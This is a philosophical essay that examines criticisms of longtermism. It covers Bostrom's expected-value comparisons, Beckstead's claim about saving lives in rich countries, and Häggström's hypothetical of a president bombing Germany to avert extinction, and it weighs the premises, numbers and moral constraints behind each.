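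Torres's buttons and Bostrom's comparison are both cases of letting die. Bostrom compares a reduction in extinction risk with the "definite provision" of some ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. If one adds the premise that people ought to do whatever has the best expected outcome, then someone who could either save a billion people from drowning or lower the risk of extinction by 10<sup>-20</sup> would have to let them drown. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, and pointing out that nobody is murdered does not make it much easier to accept.

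Torres's conclusion about killing also depends on the consequentialist assumption that no side constraint forbids it. Torres is right that a total utilitarian who is also a consequentialist, and who multiplies values by probabilities however small, must approve of killing a billion people for a risk reduction of 10<sup>-20</sup>, provided that nothing else changes. But Bostrom doesn't mention killing in his passage, and Greaves and MacAskill exclude options that do net harm in the near future from their comparison. They call this restriction "innocuous" for their purposes, so it is a step in a proof rather than a moral prohibition. It would also allow a plan that killed a thousand people now to save two thousand others now.

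In practice, killing a billion people would also bring down governments and probably start wars. It would change the risk of extinction by vastly more than 10<sup>-20</sup>, almost certainly for the worse, so Bostrom's example doesn't give even a strict consequentialist a reason to do it. But this is an inadequate moral reason against the killing, because it makes the wrongness depend on a forecast.

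The sentence in which Bostrom develops the comparison is more troubling than the multiple that critics quote. He says one might argue that saving a billion lives would also change the total amount of existential risk, and that this indirect effect, "positive or negative", is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit. On this accounting, the survival of a billion people hardly affects whether saving them was good, and the rescue would count as a loss if it raised the risk. Bostrom doesn't say that it would raise the risk, and he recommends nothing on the basis of this argument.

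### Which moral theory the sums assume

Defenders reply that the calculations depend on a moral theory. The clearest example is Bostrom's 2003 sentence containing "priority number one, two, three and four", which opens with "For standard utilitarians". Current Affairs begins its quotation after those words, so a claim about what one theory implies reads as advice for everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, includes the condition when it reports the same sentence.

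Bostrom's 2013 calculations also depend on the assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He calls this a simplified version of one important class of value theories and declines to say which theory is correct.

But later in the same paper he also gives advice to non-utilitarians. His rule, which he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it for all action motivated by an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, a concern that many people who give to charity share. He writes that the rule is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and that it is not absolutely valid because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing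 existential catastrophe.

In the same paragraph, Bostrom says that unrestricted altruism is too rare to "fritter" away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres changes the object of the verb to our resources for reducing existential risk, but Bostrom means generosity that could go to any cause. It is therefore reasonable for Torres to conclude that Bostrom would rank help for the global poor below work on existential risk. Bostrom is making a claim about priorities, and he words it dismissively. Torres reports that Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, thought the language harsh.

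Bostrom says that he is not a consequentialist. If so, he rejects the premise that would make his ranking of outcomes justify killing, and critics who attribute that premise to him should say why they don't believe him. But his statement leaves open which limits on action he accepts and how much good it would take to override them.

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a million lives also depends on a moral theory. They say it holds "according to total utilitarianism" but fails on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On that view extinction is in itself neutral at worst, because people who are never born cannot be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill still think that someone with a person-affecting view should be a strong longtermist, because a badly designed superintelligence could make life worse for enormous numbers of beings who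 will exist in any case.

Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the same institute, disputes that strong longtermism holds on so many moral views. Heikkinen argues that it conflicts deeply with the views of philosophers who deny that many small benefits, each to a different person, can together outweigh a large loss to someone else. If this is right, strong longtermism has less support than Greaves and MacAskill claim, but it is also easier to say that people need to accept its calculations only if they accept adding up benefits in this way.

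### Betting on very small chances

Someone who accepts adding up lives may still object to relying on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option. But whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires people to take such gambles whenever the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

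They don't abandon the argument, partly because the alternatives have problems too. They cite a 2020 paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which starts with a guaranteed benefit and changes it in small steps, each making success very slightly less likely and the prize far larger. Each step looks like an improvement on its own, but someone who accepts them all ends up preferring a minute chance of an enormous prize to the guaranteed benefit. To avoid this, a person must at some step refuse a slightly lower chance of success, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity" and show that it leads to extreme caution in other cases.

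Another response is to deny that value grows without limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a view on which the value of an outcome always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. On this view, for any serious sacrifice there is some probability of success so low that no benefit could justify it. The drawback is that extra wellbeing adds little value near the ceiling, so saving another million people in a universe already full of happy people would add almost nothing.

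Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities are not so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, spending it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than the helmet is to save the cyclist's life. They are less sure that this reply works for individual donors. They suppose that $10 billion achieves the same reduction and say that a donor of $10,000 then lowers the risk by one in ten billion, although their own figures give one in a hundred billion. They tentatively conclude that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable.

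This is a reasonable defence of public spending on AI safety, but it doesn't cover the passages that critics quote. The cyclist's risk is a hundred times larger than a reduction of 10<sup>-8</sup> and a hundred trillion times larger than Bostrom's 10<sup>-20</sup>. Anyone defending those calculations has to either accept fanaticism or say that nobody should act on them.

### Whether the numbers are right

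Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument but disputes Bostrom's multiplication of a 10<sup>-8</sup> reduction in extinction risk by 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. He points out that this works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>10,000,000</sup>, which reaches 10<sup>-8</sup> only if *r* is at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). Longtermists tend to put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent, so the seemingly tiny reduction would require making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than they believe this one to be.

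Greaves and MacAskill avoid this objection because they write about lowering "near-term" risk. But Thorstad's point about background risk, meaning the dangers that would remain, still applies to them. The table shows the gain from lowering this century's risk by 10<sup>-8</sup> under his model, using their restricted future of 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each.

| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one (counting this one) | Lives gained |
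|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | about 6,300 | about 630,000 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 10,000 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 500 |

Their figure of a million lives belongs in the top row. At the level of danger that many longtermists describe, the same reduction is worth 500 lives, so Torres's button that saves a million living people becomes two thousand times better than the other. The more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries will be, the less they can gain by slightly reducing the danger now. Thorstad finds the same effect in a well-known estimate for biosecurity. With a background risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost per year of life saved in one of its models rises from $31–1,600 to $12,500–625,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

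Each row of the table assumes that the risk never changes. Some longtermists expect it to be high for a century or so and then to fall permanently, and Thorstad agrees that this would keep the value of reducing it high. Even a 10 per cent chance that the danger ends with this century restores about 100,000 of the million lives to the estimate. The correction is therefore much smaller for someone who is unsure whether the risk will stay high than for someone who is confident that it will. Hayden Wilkinson says in *How to neglect the long term* that he finds a 2023 reply to Thorstad by the philosopher Richard Chappell persuasive.

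Forethought's article *Beyond Existential Risk* objects to maxipok itself without disputing the size of the future. It describes a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If survival without that government is worth 1, the expected value without it is 0.99, compared with a certain 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts.

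Bostrom's rule would give the right answer if almost every possible future were either very good or nearly worthless, since only their relative odds would then matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes him as saying that the idea of existential risk is most useful to the extent that this is true, but argues that it probably isn't. A permanent dictator, for instance, could produce a future anywhere between the best and the worst, depending on what he wanted. The article concludes that people who care about the long term should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that this century may make permanent.

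Longtermists have thus published a case against following "priority number one, two, three and four" as a rule, even for people who care only about the long run. But the article gives living people no extra weight. It counts authoritarian rule as a 5 per cent loss to the value of the future, so such a government would pass the same test if the loss were only half a per cent, whatever it did to the people living under it.

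## Whether a life saved in a rich country matters more

Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill compare living people with future ones. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead used the same reasoning to compare living people with each other. He suggests on page 11 that saving lives in poor countries may have "significantly smaller ripple effects" than saving or improving lives in rich ones, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He says that lives in rich and poor countries are about equally important to save by ordinary humanitarian standards, but that it now seems "more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal.

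Torres quotes all of this in Current Affairs, so the complaint about ellipses doesn't apply here. The problem is that Torres introduces it as a claim that we should "actually care more about people in rich countries than poor countries". Caring more about someone is different from doing more good by saving them. After a flood, a rescuer with one seat left in the boat might take a doctor before an accountant, because the doctor can treat the other survivors. The doctor's life has no more intrinsic value (value in itself) than the accountant's, but saving her has more instrumental value (value through its further effects).

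### The pages around the passage

Beckstead uses "ripple effects" to mean the consequences that spread from an ordinary good deed. If someone cures a child's blindness, the child has a better life, but the parents also gain free time, the school saves money, and the child grows up to be a more productive worker, who in turn benefits other people. Many economies have grown steadily for 200 years, and Beckstead thinks that gains like these may compound with that growth until they outweigh the benefit to the child.

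The passage about rich and poor countries is one of two examples, and the other is about factory farming. Beckstead thinks that reducing animal suffering on factory farms does little to shape the far future, so he now considers it much less important than he used to, though he then corrects this to less important in comparison with other things. In both examples, he supposes that the best ways of shaping the far future are broad, such as improving education, rather than targeted, such as deflecting asteroids. He says nobody knows whether that is true, how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach, or how good those effects are.

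He sets other limits earlier. On page 2 he explains that he uses words like "important" and "better" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world in general. Someone who read the passage in a magazine would not know that "important" had such a narrow meaning. On page 9 he sets aside whose responsibility the future is, how much the present generation should sacrifice for it, and how it compares with special obligations and issues of justice. He also says he doesn't have great confidence in his thesis.

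In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit objects that Torres rests the charge on three sentences (five, counting "Why?") of a 198-page thesis, most of which has nothing to do with rich and poor countries. But the passage was deliberate. Beckstead returns to the example on page 72, where he writes that the difference in ripple effects "wouldn't normally get much weight in deciding which lives to save", and implies that it should get more weight.

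### The argument in steps

Beckstead's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Two lives of similar length and quality have equal value in themselves.
2. Saving a life has further effects on other people, including people in the far future.
3. These effects are larger in countries with more innovation and higher productivity.
4. Effects on the far future matter much more than the benefit to the person saved.
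5. So, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country does more good.

The argument also depends on the further effects being good ones, which Beckstead doesn't say in the passage.

Few people would deny that lives have equal value in themselves, but someone who agrees can still object to choosing whom to save by how useful they are. In the early 1960s a kidney centre in Seattle had too few dialysis machines, and a committee of local citizens chose the patients, weighing factors such as income, occupation and future potential. The members could have sincerely said that every applicant's life had the same value in itself, but their critics thought that a sick person's claim to treatment shouldn't depend on their worth to society. The doctor in the flood seems different, because she is useful to people in the same emergency.

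Balwit's main defence is that Beckstead was talking only about instrumental value. This answers the accusation that he thinks less of poor people, but not the complaint that ranking people by their usefulness is unfair. Beckstead doesn't answer that complaint either, since he says he isn't addressing justice. The complaint also applies within countries. On page 71 he remarks that some people "are not productive members of society" and that helping them may have limited ripple effects, though he adds that this is not the general case and that it is often hard to predict who they will be.

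The claim that saving a life has larger ripple effects in rich countries is most plausible over a few decades and much less plausible over centuries. A commenter under Haydn Belfield's post applied the argument to the twelfth century, when saving someone in what is now Turkey, home of the engineer al-Jazari, would have seemed likely to have greater ripple effects than saving someone in war-ravaged Britain. The commenter's point was that the argument is abstract and favours whichever place is ahead at the time. The example also shows how wrong such forecasts can be, since the Industrial Revolution began in Britain some six centuries later. Beckstead's best example of lasting influence is the life of Jesus, whose effects he says nobody could have predicted. Anyone ranking lives by local productivity in the first century would have favoured Rome or Alexandria over a village in Galilee.

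### Larger effects, for better or worse

Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development, which moves the world faster along its present path, from "trajectory changes", which alter the path. Higher productivity mostly speeds up development, which he thinks matters less. He estimates that humanity could speed up its progress in this period by decades at best, whereas lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years of civilisation. The ripple effects of a productive life therefore matter mainly if faster development changes the risk of extinction.

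Beckstead illustrates this with a calculation. He supposes a 1 per cent chance of a war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that the nuclear war kills everyone. If getting through the century one year faster makes a war between these powers 1 per cent less likely, the risk of extinction falls by 10<sup>-8</sup>. With 10<sup>10</sup> expected years of civilisation at stake, that reduction adds 100 expected years. But he is open to a similar calculation in which moving faster loses 100 years. He concludes only that the effect is probably substantial, "whether positive or negative".

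This concession undermines what he wrote on page 11. If faster innovation raises the risk of extinction, for instance by bringing dangerous technologies sooner, then the larger ripple effects of saving a life in a rich country are a reason to save the person in the poor country instead. The countries with the most innovation are also building many of the technologies that longtermists fear. The commenter who wrote about al-Jazari suggests that inequality may also make societies less stable, in which case anything that widens it does harm.

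The premise that the far future matters most depends on the whole case for strong longtermism, so it is open to the same doubts about the numbers. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of his dissertation, Beckstead acknowledges that if one significantly relaxes his assumptions about adding up value and weighing risks, the far future loses much of its importance and causes such as health in poor countries become more urgent.

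### What it costs to save a life

The most obvious thing that isn't equal is the cost of saving a life. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, has in recent years estimated that its top charities save a life for very roughly $5,000. Rich countries have no comparable estimates, but their governments publish what they are prepared to pay. Britain's health service has long considered £20,000 to £30,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. At £20,000 a year, fifty years for one child would cost £1 million, or about $1.3 million. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety measures. Both figures are upper limits, and some lives in rich countries cost far less to save, but public services usually fund those measures already.

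For $1.3 million, a donor could save one person in a rich country or 260 in poor ones. If each life counts as 1, and the further effects of saving someone in a poor country are also worth 1, the 260 lives come to 520 in total. The further effects of saving the one person in a rich country would have to be worth 519 to match that. The table gives the same calculation for other assumptions.

| Further effects of saving one poor-country life | Multiple needed if a rich-country life costs $1.3 million | Multiple needed if it costs $13 million |
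|---|---|---|
| A tenth as valuable as the life itself | 2,850 | 28,590 |
| As valuable as the life itself | 519 | 5,199 |
| 100 times as valuable as the life itself | about 263 | about 2,626 |

The bottom row is closest to Beckstead's view, because he thinks the further effects may far exceed the direct benefit. Even there, the effects of saving the rich-country life would have to be more than 260 times as large. Adjusted for prices, output per person in the United States is about fifty times that in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the difference in productivity alone is much too small. Innovation is more concentrated than output, and someone who thought only frontier research mattered could argue for a multiple in the hundreds. Beckstead does not estimate the difference in either productivity or innovation. The people saved also differ in age, because malaria charities mostly save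 children under five, while much life-saving care in rich countries goes to retired people.

The phrase "other things being equal" means that the argument would change the advice to almost no donors. Balwit also notes that donations go further in poor countries, and concludes that the passage "doesn't have clear practical consequences". That conclusion is too strong, because the costs of saving a life are sometimes nearly equal. During a pandemic, an international body with a fixed stock of vaccine might pay about the same to deliver a dose to Lyon as to Kinshasa. If the dose were equally likely to save a life in either city, Beckstead's argument would favour Lyon, even with his qualification.

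### Larger families

A commenter in another thread about Torres's work guessed that Beckstead had the ranking backwards. Fertility is much higher in poor countries, and the commenter expected a larger world population to speed up growth and technological progress, so saving a life in a poor country might contribute more over the long run.

Suppose women have four children each in the poor country and 1.6 in the rich one, and that all the children survive. Since each child has two parents, each generation is twice as large as the last in the poor country and four-fifths as large in the rich one. After four generations, one saved life accounts for 16 people (2<sup>4</sup>) in the poor country and about 0.4 (0.8<sup>4</sup>) in the rich one, a ratio of 39 to 1. That would offset most of a fiftyfold gap in productivity.

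The estimate exaggerates the effect. Fertility is falling in most poor countries, and parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. More people also won't mean more inventions if most of them never get the necessary schooling. The commenter told another reader that the estimate didn't account for existential risks, so it leaves open whether faster progress is safer, which Beckstead is also unsure about. Still, a plausible assumption about family size can nearly reverse a ranking that Beckstead bases on innovation and productivity alone.

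### The charge of white supremacy

In a 2020 paper, Torres quoted Beckstead's passage and wrote, "This is overtly white-supremacist." Torres is more cautious in Current Affairs, mentioning critics who might suggest that longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy". Ansley, an American legal scholar, used the term in 1989 for a political, economic and cultural system in which white people hold most of the power and resources and many kinds of institutions reproduce their dominance daily. People can help sustain such a system without hating anyone or even thinking about race.

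Torres has a real argument for using the term in this sense. Rich countries are on the whole whiter than poor ones, and Torres points out that many poor countries are poor because of colonialism, exploitation and political meddling. A rule that directed help wherever productivity was already high would add to an advantage that came partly from injustice. This is a good objection to such a rule whatever Beckstead's motives were. A commenter under Belfield's post who admired the dissertation thought Torres was not too far wrong to apply the label, at least in its scholarly sense, but stressed that this did not make Beckstead a white supremacist.

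Most people don't know the scholarly sense of the phrase. In the thread under *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, a reader of the short book was "pretty sure" that Torres did not mean the phrase in its normal sense. Another commenter complained that rational discussion becomes very difficult when a writer uses a term with a terrible everyday meaning in a technical sense that most readers have never heard of. In *Current Affairs*, Torres names Ansley but doesn't give her definition, so a general reader will think of the Ku Klux Klan.

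Torres replied to such complaints by urging readers to give the whole chapter to a professor who works on white supremacy, and said that consulting such scholars had led to the charge. Their agreement would be good evidence that the term fits academic usage, but it would not make the term clear to anyone outside the field. A commenter on the same post called it "a pretty loaded term in a culture war", and pointed out that it could also apply to immigration restrictions, since they benefit citizens at the expense of non-citizens, who are less often white. By the same reasoning, it would cover the health budget of nearly every rich country in Europe, so it is too broad to identify what is wrong with Beckstead's argument in particular.

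The word "overtly" suggests that Beckstead openly avows white supremacy, which fits the everyday meaning of the term but not Ansley's. He doesn't mention race, and his argument favours saving a life in Japan or South Korea as much as one in Germany.

Torres also claims in Current Affairs that Greaves has explicitly endorsed Beckstead's view, but the evidence doesn't support this. In the 2020 interview that Torres quotes, Greaves says there is "a clear place" for transferring resources to the global poor, and that longtermist thought suggests "something else may be better still". She says nothing there about preferring to save people in rich countries.

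### The sentence Beckstead left out

Beckstead's defenders point to his own giving. According to Balwit, he founded the first American group of Giving What We Can and donated thousands of dollars to global poverty charities while earning about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. A commenter who corresponded with him in those years says he gave away 10 per cent of his stipend. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell. His giving and his work show that he knew how cheaply donors could save lives in poor countries, though whether an author's conduct is evidence of what a text means is a separate question.

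That makes it odder that Beckstead left it out. Under Belfield's post, one commenter said that a parenthesis noting that it is typically many orders of magnitude cheaper to save lives in poor countries would have removed the objection. ("Many" is an overstatement, since the ratios above are between two and four orders of magnitude.) Another thought that anyone arguing for a troubling conclusion should support it strongly, or at least admit how speculative the premises are, and should be wary of any argument for giving priority to "people like ourselves". A defender answered that a philosophy dissertation is the right place for "decoupling", which means considering an argument apart from its real-world associations. Someone replied that Beckstead could have made the same point with the parenthesis included. This seems right, since the addition would have taken one line and would not have made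 the argument harder for philosophers to follow.

The commenter who proposed the parenthesis compared the passage to a memo that Larry Summers signed in 1991 as chief economist of the World Bank. The memo made an economic case for moving polluting industries to poor countries, arguing in part that the cost of illness and death from pollution depends on lost earnings, which are lowest where wages are lowest. Summers later said the memo was meant to be ironic. The commenter mentioned it alongside Texaco's open pools of toxic waste in the Ecuadorian rainforest, a practice that went back to the 1970s, without claiming that one caused the other. The commenter was worried about the effect of such arguments, and said nobody should be surprised if companies pollute more in poor countries when prominent people argue that it is all right.

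Both texts treat people's lower earnings as a reason to count their deaths as a smaller loss to the world. But the memo measured the harm itself by lost earnings, while Beckstead counted productivity only for its effects on others. The memo also recommended exposing people to a danger, whereas Beckstead compared saving one life with saving another.

Summers's memo acknowledged that people might object on moral and social grounds, and readers were appalled anyway. A general disclaimer about justice might have helped Beckstead just as little, and he had already written such a disclaimer two pages earlier. The fact about cost is different because it reverses the practical advice for most donors. Beckstead does not appear to have answered the charge in public, so it is unclear whether he would now add that fact or withdraw the example.

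## From ranking outcomes to permitting harm

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that the agency has credible evidence that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The man has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström says that a president who believed Bostrom's argument and could do the arithmetic might conclude that it was worth killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

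Häggström wrote this as a warning about how people might use the argument. He found it hard to see a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning and was inclined to accept it in the abstract, but the thought of politicians taking it literally made him extremely uneasy. It reminded him of the saying about omelettes and broken eggs, which people have used to excuse genocide for the sake of a future utopia. Torres goes further and treats the example as showing what Bostrom's kind of longtermism gives people reason to do.

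### The president's arithmetic

Germany has about 84 million people. If extinction would prevent Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, then removing a one-in-a-million risk of it would save an expected 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup> lives. The president would expect to save about 120 people for each person he killed. If he counts only the eight billion people now alive, the same reduction would save an expected 8,000 lives, and he would kill more than 10,000 people for each one he expected to save.

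Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gets the same two totals, 8,000 and 10 billion, for a company deciding whether to release an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. In that case, the calculation supports restraint because the company would be creating the risk. In the German case, the risk comes from someone else, and the president can remove it only by killing bystanders.

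The table shows how much the result depends on the estimate of the future. Its two middle rows both use Greaves and MacAskill's restricted figure, but only one applies Thorstad's correction for the dangers that would remain.

| Lives at stake in extinction | Expected lives gained | Result after 84 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> (people now alive) | 8,000 | a loss of about 84 million |
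| 10<sup>14</sup>, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every later century | 1 million | a loss of 83 million |
| 10<sup>14</sup>, with no later risk | 100 million | a gain of 16 million |
| 10<sup>16</sup>, with no later risk | 10 billion | a gain of 9.9 billion |

For a president who counted only living people, bombing Germany would break even if the lunatic had about a 1 per cent chance of success. So a strict consequentialist with no interest in the far future could also end up bombing Germany, if the threat were likely enough. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives lowers the break-even probability to about one in 120 million, which is more than a million times smaller.

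It also leaves very little room for gentler methods. Suppose the president could order a manhunt that would hurt nobody and had a 99 per cent chance of catching the man. On the bottom row, the manhunt is worth 9.9 billion lives, and the attack is worth 9.916 billion after subtracting its victims. The attack comes out 16 million lives ahead because the population of Germany is less than 1 per cent of the lives at stake.

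The calculation subtracts the people killed but not the descendants they would have had. If the world's population stayed 1 per cent smaller for the rest of the billion years, the loss would be about 10<sup>14</sup> lives, ten thousand times the expected gain. The president therefore has to assume that other people will have enough children to eventually bring the population back to the size it would have been.

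### The premises

To get from Bostrom's sums to the attack, a critic needs four premises:

1. The value of the future is vast, with at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives depending on humanity's survival.
2. Small probabilities count in full, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives is worth as much as saving 10<sup>10</sup> for certain.
3. We may do whatever has the highest expected value.
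4. Killing everyone in Germany would lower the risk of extinction, and no other option has a higher expected value.
5. So the president may kill everyone in Germany.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill all assert something like the first premise, though Bostrom makes it depend on a simplified theory of value. It is also the premise Torres disputes most directly. In one of Torres's examples, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years, while Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born then. Torres says that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to stop him if we had perfect knowledge, which we virtually never do, but that torturing Suzy would not be permissible in any way. A total utilitarian who is also a consequentialist must treat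 the two cases alike if the lives would have been equally good.

In this example, Torres objects to counting as victims people who will never exist. The objection does not depend on a ban on harmful means, since Torres allows for the sake of argument that torturing Joey might be right. Someone who agrees with Torres about Suzy would reject the president's calculation even if they thought killing a few to save many was sometimes right.

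Torres makes the same point with a runaway trolley heading down an empty track. If it continues, a complicated chain of causes will prevent five people from ever being born. A switch would send it towards one living person instead. Torres writes that Beckstead would "apparently" throw the switch. Torres is responding to Balwit's remark that Beckstead values the lives of rich and poor people equally. That remark is about value, so to predict what Beckstead would do at the switch, Torres must also assume that unborn lives have equal value and that the third premise holds.

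The calculations about tiny reductions in risk assume the second premise, so they are open to the charge of fanaticism. Belfield says that longtermists don't need such small numbers. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and thinks that good policies such as arms control could lower the risk by 1 to 10 per cent. This is a good defence of spending money on arms control, but it makes the problem of harmful means worse, because an act that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation, even without counting future lives.

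Torres argues that the calculations should use infinity, since some physicists have speculated that our descendants could escape into other universes. That would make the case for the attack harder to state, because the president could no longer use expected value to choose between the attack and a manhunt. One-millionth of an infinite value is still infinite, and so is the expected value of a manhunt that has any chance of working.

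None of these authors asserts the third premise in the arithmetic or in the passages about past catastrophes. Bostrom's remarks on preemptive force come closer to a claim that harm is permissible, but they are separate from the arithmetic. Torres answers that it hardly matters whether Bostrom is a consequentialist, because the criticism is of the position Bostrom sets out, and adds that people can be consequentialists while denying it. Both points are true in general. But if the criticism is of the position Bostrom set out, a critic cannot add a premise to that position and attribute the conclusion to him.

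Torres also quotes Joseph Carlsmith, who told an audience of effective altruists that the simplest argument for the long-term future is for hedonistic total utilitarians. Carlsmith was talking about why the future matters, which supports the first premise. It doesn't follow that his audience thinks they may do anything for the sake of the future.

In the New Statesman, Torres asks what is "off the table" for someone who believes that the ends justify the means and that the end is a paradise of infinite value. The answer may well be "nothing". But Torres only supposes the missing premise that would permit an atrocity, which is that the ends justify the means. Torres would have to show that longtermists believe this, or are likely to come to believe it.

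Häggström builds part of the fourth premise into his story by giving the agency no way to find the man. He doubts that the rest of the premise is true.

### Whether the attack would lower the risk

Häggström points out that the annihilation of Germany would damage international stability, and he thinks it would raise the risk of extinction through nuclear war by more than one in a million. That seems almost certain, because Germany belongs to NATO, American troops are stationed there, and other nuclear powers would have to interpret the launch within minutes.

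If the attack added as much extinction risk as it removed, the president would have killed 84 million people for nothing. On the estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the attack is expected to kill more people than it saves if it removes one in a million of extinction risk but adds 0.992 in a million. The 84 million deaths account only for the difference between those two figures. The rest of the calculation depends on a forecast about international politics that nobody could make to within one part in a million.

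This is a strong practical reason against the attack, and many real atrocities would have similar side effects. But, as Häggström says, we should wonder whether we can trust world leaders to understand such points. A frightened president might fail to consider the side effects, or accept an adviser's assurance that they were small. He might also kill in secret, or choose victims whose deaths would provoke no one, which would make the argument from instability much weaker.

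A policy of attacking whenever the sum came out positive would have another side effect. The world's population would fill about 95 countries as populous as Germany. If each contained a lunatic with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the president attacked the countries one at a time, he would kill everybody to remove a total risk of about one in 10,000. A careful consequentialist would notice this and stop, but someone who judged each case separately and valued the last attack as highly as the first would continue. Häggström warns of a similar mistake about AI. If a company may accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction for one release, then it and its rivals may presumably accept it for the next, and after 35 releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

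### Side constraints

According to Torres's 2020 paper, Häggström gives up total utilitarianism and adopts an absolute constraint, writing that "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake. His case doesn't rest on international stability. He rejects the third premise, though he still thinks Bostrom's comparison of outcomes has a lot in its favour. His position shows that someone can accept the comparison without accepting the massacre.

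An absolute constraint protects the people of Germany under any estimate of the future, but it would also forbid killing one innocent person to save everyone alive, even if nothing else could save them and that person was going to die anyway. Many people who would never bomb Germany wouldn't accept a constraint that strict.

Absolutists also have to decide what to do about risk. Suppose the president orders the manhunt and gives the police guns. There is some chance that an officer will shoot the wrong man. If the constraint forbids any chance of killing an innocent person, it rules out the manhunt, along with most policing and much ordinary driving. If it allows small chances, absolutists have to say how small, and enough acceptable acts can together make an innocent death nearly certain. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006).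 It doesn't help defend the president, who would be killing 84 million people with near certainty, but it shows why philosophers who believe in constraints often avoid absolute ones.

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a smaller version of this question. It struck down a provision that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that the state may not use innocent passengers as mere objects to rescue other people. The judges thought those lives were equally protected even if the passengers had only minutes to live. But the court noted that the provision did not concern attacks meant to destroy the state and its legal order, so the ruling did not settle what the state may do when its own survival is at stake.

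Belfield replies to the German example more briefly. He calls it a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, like the case of the Colosseum, in which the pleasure of a large enough crowd seems to outweigh the agony of the victim. He says that longtermism need not rest on utilitarianism, and that it is odd to bring this charge against people who give such priority to peace and disarmament. He also mentions the reply that other ethical views are committed to such acts. That reply does not solve the problem, because a longtermist who holds any moral theory that would approve of killing everyone in a country to prevent extinction still has to explain when the killing would be right.

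### Moral uncertainty

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit says that longtermists' strong emphasis on moral uncertainty tempers any tendency towards extreme actions that only one moral view would support. She mentions the book on the subject that Ord and MacAskill wrote with Krister Bykvist. The idea is attractive, because a president who is unsure whether total utilitarianism is true should hesitate before killing 84 million people on that basis.

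How much the president should hesitate depends on how he combines the theories. One method multiplies the value each theory assigns to an act by the probability he gives that theory. Suppose he gives total utilitarianism a 1 per cent chance of being right and gives the other 99 per cent to a view that counts only living people. Under total utilitarianism, the attack gains about 9.9 billion lives, or 99 million after weighting. Under the other view, it loses 84 million, or 83 million after weighting. This method still favours the attack, although he is almost sure that total utilitarianism is false.

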